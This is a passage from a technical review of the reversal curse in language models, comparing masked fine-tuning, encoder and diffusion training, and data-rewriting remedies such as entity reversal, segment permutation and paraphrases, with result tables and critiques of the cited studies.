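| Test set | Encoder with masking | Decoder-only with masked fine-tuning | Training never hides A |
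|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Both objectives also beat left-to-right training on Semantic Structure. Left-to-right training scored close to zero on all four sets.

BERT-Large did much better than Gemma even though it has 340 million parameters to Gemma's 4 billion. But the two models differ in almost every other way too, including their pretraining and the share of tokens hidden in training (15% for BERT, anywhere from 5% to 95% for Gemma), so this result doesn't show that encoders are better at reversal. The closest comparison is between Gemma with masked fine-tuning and Gemma with left-to-right training, but the first was the instruction-tuned version and the second was the base model, which could explain a small difference between them. The 45-point difference on the celebrities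 is harder to attribute to instruction tuning, since instruction-tuned left-to-right models also fail on these facts.

An appendix to the paper reports a test for the over-reversal that Kassner and colleagues had found in BERT. Models trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" never filled the blank in "glon are more dangerous than □" with "femp". So they hadn't just learned to name one creature whenever they saw the other, and their correct reversals must depend on the wording of the comparison.

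The models also passed the same check on Simple Reversal, but this is less impressive because each entity there has its own fact for every relation. The models had therefore already learned a different, correct answer to the question.

### What the zeros mean

Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid A. This supports the view that a model has to practise producing A, not just see it. But the encoder also had no practice with the kind of blank used in the test, and it might have failed for that reason alone. Coda-Forno and colleagues call the same entity the source of a fact whichever order the sentence states it in, so never hiding the source also meant never hiding it in the reversed sentences about other facts.

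A left-to-right model is trained on reverse queries about the other facts, since it has to predict the last word of every reversed sentence. The only training it lacks is predicting A from B for the test facts, and it still scores close to zero.

Masked fine-tuning narrows the requirement to producing A when it is hidden. The model writes out the whole sentence every time, so it always has to produce A, but it can just copy A if A is visible in the masked version.

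The researchers then varied which parts of the three-token facts training could hide. For the decoder-only model, every variant that sometimes hid A scored above zero. The encoder succeeded reliably only when training hid both A and B. B's position probably explains the difference. In masked fine-tuning, the decoder-only model reads "□ married Bob" before it writes "Ann", so Bob is to the left of the answer, as in a reverse query. The encoder sees Bob to the right of the answer and has to transfer what it learns to queries where Bob is on the left.

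The theory of Jeon and colleagues doesn't explain why the encoder also needs training on predicting B, because hiding Ann raises the entry leading from Bob to Ann, while hiding Bob changes other entries. But their one-layer model has no relations to learn, whereas this encoder had to learn 20 relations and their inverses. Perhaps predicting both entities helps it match each relation with its inverse.

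Another experiment hid A and the relation during training, but never B, and then tested whether the model could produce B given A. The model scored 0%, even though this is a forward query about a sentence it had seen many times. This may be because reading "Bob" trains Bob's column of the table $Y$, but producing "Bob" as an answer requires Bob's row. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on questions and answers often computes the loss only on the answers, so a model may learn to use a name that appears in the questions without learning to produce it. LLaDA was fine-tuned in a similar way in *DiffER*, where mostly only the answers were hidden.

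### Two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether a model that can answer in both directions has a single representation of the fact. They recorded the network's internal activity at the point where it answers the forward query and the reverse query, then measured the distance between the two patterns, averaged over 20 facts.

The two directions of a fact were far apart under both objectives. In the encoder, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact. In the model with masked fine-tuning, facts about the same entity A were closer to each other, but a fact was still far from its reverse.

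Two patterns can be far apart and still be connected in a regular way. In some word representations, for example, the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". To look for such a connection, the researchers subtracted the reverse pattern from the forward one for each fact and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. With masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from differences between unrelated facts. With the encoder, it mainly confused reversals with differences between facts about the same A.

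The paper concludes that the models store the two directions separately. The details are less clear, because the distances suggest that masked fine-tuning groups facts by entity more than the encoder does, while the paper interprets the classifier results as showing the opposite. The classifier also tests for a fairly constant shift from a fact to its reverse. If the model used a matrix to turn one pattern into the other, the shift would be different for every fact, and the classifier could miss the connection.

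*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim et al., 2026) provides some evidence for matrices of this kind. It reports that training on relational data can produce bilinear representations, in which a matrix $R$ stands for the relation and the strength of a fact is $a^\top R\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for its two entities. Since $a^\top R\,b=b^\top R^\top a$, the same matrix serves both directions. Kim et al. found that these representations helped models stay logically consistent after someone edited a fact stored in their weights. So masking may usually produce separate entries, but these may not be the only way a transformer can store a relation.

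### Why the two accounts don't conflict

Shared storage and separate entries sound like rival theories. The table $Y$ shows that they can both be right:

| Sentence with a blank | Answer | Entry that leads to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann married □ | Bob | $Y_{\text{Bob},\text{Ann}}$ |
| □ married Ann | Bob | $Y_{\text{Bob},\text{Ann}}$ |
| □ married Bob | Ann | $Y_{\text{Ann},\text{Bob}}$ |
| Bob married □ | Ann | $Y_{\text{Ann},\text{Bob}}$ |

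Jeon and colleagues claim that the last two sentences share an entry. On this account, a fact has two entries, one for each answer, and each works on either side of the blank. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared "Ann married □" with "Bob married □", which use different entries in the theory as well.

On this reading, any-order training teaches a model two separate associations, one when it hides Ann and one when it hides Bob, rather than a single concept of the marriage that works in both directions. Left-to-right training teaches only one of them. This would explain why accuracy collapses when training never hides one of the names, and why the internal patterns for the two directions have so little in common.

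A direct test of shared storage would be to measure the distance between the patterns for "□ married Bob" and "Bob married □". If those two were also as far apart as unrelated facts, that would be evidence against shared storage. Coda-Forno and colleagues regard the question of separate memories as partly a matter of implementation, since an encoder that answers an unseen reverse query has generalized in its behaviour regardless of how it stores the fact.

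### Why BERT can still reverse

BERT uses learned absolute positions, which gave the worst reverse scores in the one-layer tests. But both BERT-Large and the BERT model in Kassner et al. answered most reverse queries correctly in mixed tests.

Absolute positions weaken the transfer without ruling it out. With these positions, the formula for Ann's score becomes, in its simplest form,

$$z_{\text{Ann}}=\sum_k\alpha_k\,(Y_{\text{Ann},\,x_k}+P_{\text{Ann},\,k}),$$

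where the new term $P$ depends on the position but not on which token is there. Bob's entry is still the same on both sides. But the model has learned to rely on it in combination with the positions it saw in training, and attention also depends on those positions. In a deeper network, later layers mix the two terms further. This fits the 11.5% and 27.8% in the one-layer tests, which are low but not zero.

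The training data in the one-layer tests contained no reversed pairs, whereas the BERT experiments included many reversed facts about other entities. If BERT learned from those facts to use names on either side of a blank, it can use what it learned about Ann from "□ married Bob" to fill the blank in "Bob married □". BERT-Large's pretraining data also contained names in many positions.

This explanation needs a separate test, such as fine-tuning BERT-Large on the celebrities in only one order and then asking it for the missing names. If the reversed examples account for most of its accuracy, that accuracy should fall sharply without them. A model with relative positions, trained and tested in the same way, should lose less accuracy.

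### The reversal curse as a binding problem

Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to how transformers represent concepts. The binding problem, a long-standing question in neuroscience and cognitive science, is how a system combines separate pieces of information into a coherent whole. Wang and Sun conjecture that transformers do this badly in two ways: they represent the same concept inconsistently, and they entangle the representations of different concepts.

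The table $Y$ illustrates how inconsistency could cause the reversal curse. It has a column for Bob as a word the model reads and a row for Bob as a word it produces, and nothing requires the two to agree. Learning to produce "Bob" after "Ann" therefore doesn't change what the model does when it reads "Bob". The encoder that read B in every training sentence but could never produce it shows the same split. If the model used one representation of Bob for both purposes, a single fact could affect both directions. Entanglement would cause a different problem, since changing what the model has learned about Bob could disturb what it has learned about other people.

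Wang and Sun's remedy is a model based on JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), a design that learns by predicting the internal representation of missing content instead of its exact tokens. They report that it is the first to break the reversal curse without non-causal masking or specialized data augmentation, such as adding reversed copies of the facts. However, its training objective is no longer ordinary next-token prediction. Adding memory layers that keep concepts apart improved generalization further, which supports their diagnosis of entanglement.

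The result shows that reversal doesn't require bidirectional attention, as masked fine-tuning had already suggested. It also goes beyond what masking achieves, according to Coda-Forno and colleagues' account of masking. They had called for objectives or architectures that link the two directions of a fact, so that a model doesn't have to learn each one separately. A shared representation of each entity is one way to do this.

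## Changing the objective compared with rewriting the data

A left-to-right model can learn to answer reverse queries with no change to its objective if its training data puts B before A. Researchers have made such data by reversing texts, shuffling their parts, paraphrasing them and adding inferences to them. Pan and colleagues compared two of these methods with masked fine-tuning, which trains a left-to-right model to restore a masked document, and found that masked fine-tuning did far better. But masked fine-tuning also rewrites the training examples, so its success doesn't show that the objective has to change.

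### Reversing the text

Golovneva and colleagues add a reversed copy of each training text, reversing it by token, by word or by entity. Entity reversal keeps names intact, so it needs a program to find them. A fourth version, random segment reversal, cuts the text at random into segments of 1 to $k$ tokens, reverses the order of the segments and puts a marker between them. This doesn't require finding names, and the cuts change on each pass.

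The researchers first tried this in a mixed test, with pairs of made-up names. These are the accuracies on reverse queries, in percent:

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus word reversal | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Plus random segments, up to 2 words | 100 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| Plus random segments, up to 5 words | 100 | 100 | 100 |
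| Plus entity reversal | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Word reversal does much better on two-word names than the factorization account predicts, and better than token reversal did in Kitouni and colleagues' test, where it scored zero. Word reversal fails on longer names, as the account predicts.

When asked for the invented celebrities' names in the reverse direction, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 89.7% after entity reversal and 99.0% after random segment reversal. When asked for descriptions, it scored 4%, 6% and 70%. Random segment reversal did poorly on descriptions when the longest segment was shorter than a typical description, which supports the idea that BICO and blank infilling fail on description-first facts because they almost never hide a whole description. The model was trained with ordinary next-token prediction, and longer segments were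 enough to recover the descriptions.

Reverse training doubles the number of training tokens. Entity reversal also requires finding names, which takes so much computation that Golovneva and colleagues used it on only 5% of the reversed text when they pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used word reversal on the rest. This model was trained on 1 trillion tokens in both directions, and a comparison model was trained on 2 trillion ordinary tokens. When given a parent and ten attempts to name the celebrity child, the reverse-trained model succeeded 10.4% of the time and the comparison model 3.9%. On standard benchmarks, a model pretrained with random segment reversal averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary training with the same computation and 47.5% for ordinary training on the same data.

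### Shuffling meaningful chunks

In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) first tested whether the order of the names or the wording of the relation causes the failure. They trained Llama 7B on sentences such as "A's father is B". The model was correct 92% of the time on "Whose child is A?", which changes the relation word but keeps the names in order. It was correct only 6% of the time on "Who is B's child?", which also reverses the order. Reversing the order therefore did far more harm than changing the relation word.

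Their remedy uses a second language model with 13 billion parameters to split each sentence into names and phrases. They then train on these chunks in original, reverse or random order, each a third of the time, with markers around the altered versions. On the invented celebrities, accuracy at producing names in reverse rose from 0% to 100%, compared with 68% for BICO. The BLEU score for producing descriptions in reverse rose from about 20 to 84, matching the score in the forward direction.

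Splitting the text requires running the second model over all of it. In a test on 100 question-answer pairs, the method also lowered the forward score from 100% to 90%, while raising the reverse score from 3% to 87%. Guo and colleagues also tried cutting sentences into fixed-length chunks, which doesn't require the second model. With five-word chunks, accuracy on celebrity names was just as high, but the reverse score on the question-answer pairs was only 52%.

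### Paraphrases and added inferences

Paraphrases help with reverse queries mainly when they change the order of the information, and the paraphrases in the 2023 experiments did not change it. Pan and colleagues tested paraphrases that kept the order and paraphrases that changed it, using Wikipedia articles about events in 2025 and ten paraphrases per article. Llama 8B scored 28.2% on reverse queries without paraphrases, 39.6% with paraphrases that kept the order and 62.8% with paraphrases that changed it. The three other left-to-right models reached 55% to 64% with reordered paraphrases. A stronger model had to write the paraphrases, and people had to check them.

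Language models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) use this ability to expand the fine-tuning data in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They ask a language model to write down what follows from each training text, then add these inferences to the data. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, this raised accuracy on reversed celebrity facts from near zero to nearly perfect.

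The test compared the probabilities of four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored lower because the model gave higher probabilities to names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question. This fits the finding that A must be a prediction target.

Generating the added inferences takes extra computation before training. The method also gets some help from an example of a reversal in the prompt for rewriting single sentences: "trillips are taller than zax" becomes "zax are shorter than trillips". Someone therefore has to anticipate that the model will need reversed facts.

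### How masked fine-tuning works

Pan and colleagues wanted to give ordinary left-to-right models the advantages of masked diffusion models without changing their architecture. For each document, masked fine-tuning works as follows:

1. Draw a masking rate between 5% and 95%.
2. Replace that share of the document's tokens, chosen at random, with a mask token. For Llama this is a reserved token that ordinary text doesn't use.
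3. Put the masked copy in the user's prompt, with an instruction to restore the original.
4. Train the model to write out the full document as its answer, using next-token prediction. Only the answer counts towards the loss.
5. Draw a new rate and new positions the next time the document comes up.

After training, the model answers ordinary questions with no masks in the prompt.

If the masked copy is "□ □ married Bob Ray", the model generates "Ann Lee" after processing the husband's name. This is similar to blank infilling, but with causal attention throughout.

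### The direct comparison

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA and four left-to-right models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. All were versions trained to follow instructions. There were three datasets:

- 60 statements about invented celebrities, half with the name first and half with the description first.
- 100 invented biographies of six sentences each, which give the name only at the start. A reverse query lists three facts and asks for the name.
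- 94 Wikipedia articles about recent events, with questions in both directions.

The training data contained no deliberately reversed facts except in the remedies designed to add them. For the celebrities and biographies this is a forward-only test. The reverse scores, in percent, were:

| Model and training | Celebrities, name first | Celebrities, description first | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
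| Llama 8B, ordinary | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama 8B, same-order paraphrases | 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 8B, entity reversal | 12.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 8B, masked fine-tuning | 94.9 | 92.3 | 59.8 | 93.0 |
| LLaDA, diffusion training | 91.3 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 77.8 |

The other left-to-right models had similar results. After masked fine-tuning, their reverse scores were 90% to 93% on name-first celebrities, 93% to 97% on description-first ones, 62% to 75% on biographies and 87% to 91% on Wikipedia.

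The second row of the table is a better baseline than the first. Without paraphrases, Llama 8B scored only 37% on forward queries about name-first facts and 2% on those about description-first facts, so it had hardly learned them in a usable form. With paraphrases, it scored over 90% on both but still failed on reverse queries. Masked fine-tuning needed only one wording of each fact. Adding paraphrases improved its reverse score on biographies from 59.8% to 81.6% but lowered it on Wikipedia from 93.0% to 79.4%. Perhaps the paraphrases led the model to word its answers differently from the original article, which would lower its score under the study's scoring method.

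That scoring measures the share of words in the correct answer that appear anywhere in the response, with no penalty for extra words. The Wikipedia articles were 110 to 125 tokens long and responses could run to 128, so a model could recite a whole article and get full marks. At least one did when asked for the dates of a hockey tournament. Reciting the right article for a reverse query is a kind of reversal, because the model still has to get from a later detail to that article. But the Wikipedia scores don't show that the model can pick out the right answer.

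Pan and colleagues also reported each model's score from the point in training where it did best on the test questions, which somewhat inflates every method's score. Coda-Forno and colleagues used the same masking method with a Gemma model and got 45% on the celebrities, counting only responses that gave the correct entity. They also prompted the model with an unfinished sentence instead of a chat-format question. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, so 95% is probably at the high end of what to expect.

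The poor result for entity reversal should also be read with caution. Pan and colleagues got 12.5% with it, while Golovneva and colleagues got 89.7% on a very similar task. The most likely reason is that the original celebrity data gives 30 wordings of each fact, whereas Pan and colleagues' reverse training seems to have used just one. Pan and colleagues also didn't combine entity reversal with paraphrases or try reversing random segments, which worked best for Golovneva and colleagues. The comparison is good evidence that masked fine-tuning needs less variety in its training data, but it probably understates how well reverse training works when the data is varied enough.

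### What makes masked fine-tuning work

Masked fine-tuning puts a different text in front of the document on every pass. To test whether this variety alone helps, Pan and colleagues replaced the masked copy with random tokens. Accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, and the reversal curse returned. Leaving the copy unmasked also failed completely, because the model could copy the whole document from the prompt. The method evidently needs a prompt that shows only part of the document.

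Pan and colleagues conclude from the random-token control that the benefit comes from the objective, not from data augmentation. But the control rules out only augmentation with text unrelated to the document, and a masked copy of the document is also added text.

Pan and colleagues also tried fixed masking rates on the celebrity data. Rates of 50% and 75% worked as well as random ones for LLaDA and for masked fine-tuning, though results varied a good deal between rates. They suggest that a diffusion model needs varied rates to learn to fill in masks, but can then learn new facts at a fixed rate. This would help explain why BERT's 15% rate works so badly when a model has to learn everything from scratch.

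The benefits also extend to arithmetic. When Pan and colleagues masked parts of the worked solutions to arithmetic problems, Llama 3B reached 73.5% accuracy on new problems, compared with 68.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen 4B gained about one percentage point.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Before training | During training | When answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity reversal | A program finds the names | Twice as many texts | No change |
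| Random segment reversal | Nothing | Twice as many texts | No change |
| Shuffled chunks | A language model splits every sentence | No extra texts | No change |
| Reordered paraphrases | A language model rewrites every text | More varied texts | No change |
| Added inferences | A language model writes them | More texts | No change |
| Masked fine-tuning | Nothing | Twice the computation per step | No change |
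| Diffusion training | Requires a diffusion model | About the same per step | More computation |

Masked fine-tuning doubles the computation because each example contains the document twice. Pan and colleagues found that on Llama 8B, computation per step rose from 92 to 199 trillion operations and peak memory rose from 38 to 51 gigabytes, but time per step rose by only a fifth.

They argue that faster learning makes up for this, with convergence more than twice as fast as the other methods, but their own results show the opposite. They fitted each accuracy curve on the Wikipedia data with $A(1-e^{-kx})$, where $x$ is the number of steps, $A$ is the final accuracy and a larger $k$ means faster convergence. Masked fine-tuning had the smallest $k$ of the five methods in both directions. For reverse queries it was 0.0029, compared with 0.0130 for same-order paraphrases.

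Masked fine-tuning converges slowly, but it is still a reasonable use of computation because it reaches a higher reverse score than paraphrase training. By these curves, it passes the paraphrase-trained model's final reverse score (36%) after about 180 steps, which take as much computation as 390 ordinary steps.

The paraphrases of the Wikipedia articles also came to only about 100,000 tokens, roughly as many as masked fine-tuning processes in six steps. A more serious obstacle to using paraphrases on a large scale is that a stronger model has to write them and people have to check them.

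### Reversal without reversed sentences

All the data remedies so far show the model A after B. Ma and colleagues avoided even that in the experiment that raised a small Llama model's reverse accuracy to about 50%. For each couple, the training data contained three questions with their answers:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

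In the test, the model then had to name Bob's wife. No training example had the model read "Bob" and produce "Alice", and the objective and attention pattern were standard.

The plain identity statement from their theory, "The name of Alice is Alice", left the Llama model's reverse accuracy at zero. Only the roundabout version with "Alice's husband" worked. That version has the model produce Alice as the answer to a question about a wife, so A is still a prediction target.

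The method is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers but only 10% for names of three tokens. It also fell from 55% to 12% when weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was reduced from 0.30 to 0.15. The model sometimes answered "Bob" when asked for the wife of Bob, because it had learned from the training examples to repeat a name from the question. So the result matters more for the theory of the reversal curse than as a practical remedy.

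### Whether objective and data can be separated

The difference between changing the objective and changing the data looks smaller once we write down what the model has read at the moment it must produce "Ann":

| Training | Text before "Ann" |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Nothing |
| Token reversal | Ray Bob married Lee |
| Entity reversal | Bob Ray married |
| Reordered paraphrase | Bob Ray is the husband of |
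| Masked fine-tuning | □ □ married Bob Ray |

An encoder trained with masking also receives "□ □ married Bob Ray", but as context to the left and right of the position it is filling in, not as a separate copy. The last three rows all train the model to predict "Ann" from "Bob Ray", and then "Lee" from "Bob Ray" and "Ann", which left-to-right training does not.

We can turn any prediction of one token from a set of others into a left-to-right example by putting the known tokens first and the target after them. For a decoder-only model, we can therefore describe the same training as either a change to the objective or a rewriting of the data. Guo and colleagues' method is permutation training with chunks in place of tokens. Pan and colleagues describe their method both ways, as a "demasking objective" and as a rewriting of the training sample that leaves the objective unchanged.

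The correspondence is imperfect because, unlike a diffusion model, a model in masked fine-tuning is never trained to predict a late word while the early ones are missing. By the time it writes "Bob", it has already written "Ann Lee married", even if the masked copy hid those words. This hardly matters for reverse queries, because A comes first and no earlier words reveal it.

It is more useful to compare the methods by how much someone has to know about the text. Masking and random segment reversal are automatic, whereas entity reversal requires finding the names, and paraphrases and inferences require understanding the sentence. Random segment reversal therefore changes the data but has the main advantage usually claimed for changing the objective, although someone has to choose a segment length that covers the longest answer.

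### What each approach does better

Masking at random rates prepares a model for questions that nobody anticipated. It hides names without having to identify them first, and it hides parts of the description, so the model also trains on incomplete clues. Reversal doesn't provide this training. In Golovneva and colleagues' test on 100,000 invented biographies, a model trained with entity reversal could name a person from all six facts 99% of the time and from three of them 88% of the time, but never from the birth date alone. They explain that the name comes after all the other facts in a reversed biography, so the model learns to produce it from all of them together.

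In Kitouni and colleagues' biography test, uniform-rate masking scored 68% when given only the birth date. Their dataset had a tenth as many people, and therefore fewer shared birthdays, but that can't explain a score of zero. Rewriting the data could provide the same advantage if random facts were dropped from each reversed biography, which would amount to masking.

A model can also treat reversed text as ordinary statements unless markers surround it, as Kitouni and colleagues showed with chains of three entities. Golovneva and colleagues argue that a model can recognize reversed text from its syntax, like a second language, but a short sentence can still be grammatical when reversed, as when "Ann likes Bob" becomes "Bob likes Ann." Masking avoids this problem because it leaves every word in its place.

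Rewriting the data works with existing models and leaves them as fast as before. Diffusion models need far more computation to generate an answer, because they can't reuse earlier calculations in the usual way. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that a diffusion model filling in one token per step needs 16 times as much computation as a left-to-right model to generate 16 tokens, and 4,700 times as much to generate 4,096. Filling in several tokens at once reduces this, and much of the work can run in parallel. Masked fine-tuning has the same advantage as rewriting the data, because the finished model is an ordinary left-to-right one.

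Rewritten data can also contain information that masking the original can't provide. "Femp are more dangerous than glon" doesn't include the word "less", so hiding parts of it can't teach a model that "less dangerous" is the inverse of "more dangerous". An added inference can state the reversed fact, which matters most for a model trained from scratch. Lampinen and colleagues found that their added inferences also helped with simple syllogisms, which require combining two statements.

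### Learning more from repeated data

Any-order training may also get more out of a limited amount of text than left-to-right training does. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models on small datasets, repeating the data up to 800 times. With 100 million tokens, the best left-to-right model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and more passes made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about 100 passes, compared with four for left-to-right models.

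The estimate that diffusion models need 16 times as much computation comes from training on each text once, so it doesn't measure how well they do when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. Ni and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion tokens of distinct text matched a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion. But they estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training computation to reach their best performance.

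Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned models on new facts. Llama trained without paraphrases improved briefly and then got worse, while LLaDA kept improving.

Researchers disagree about where the advantage comes from, and its source affects whether rewritten data could provide it too. Prabhudesai and colleagues credit the variety of prediction orders. They trained left-to-right models on the same text in its normal order and in fixed random permutations, and the loss fell as they added orders. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of a diffusion model. Masking some of the input while keeping the usual order didn't help.

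Ni and colleagues found that masking the input helped left-to-right models, but even at the best masking rate, 10%, they remained well behind diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that a model with masked input and an ordinary left-to-right loss did almost exactly as well as a full diffusion model. These results may differ because Ni and colleagues used fixed masking rates, whereas diffusion training varies them, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

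If models learn more from limited text because they train on a variety of orders, the and same predictions that allow them to reverse a fact also produce this gain, and shuffled data could provide both benefits. If masked input is enough to produce the gain, the two benefits are separate, because a left-to-right model trained on masked input still gets no practice at producing A from B. None of these three studies tested reverse queries, so they can't show whether a model that learns more from repeated text also gets better at reversing the facts in it.
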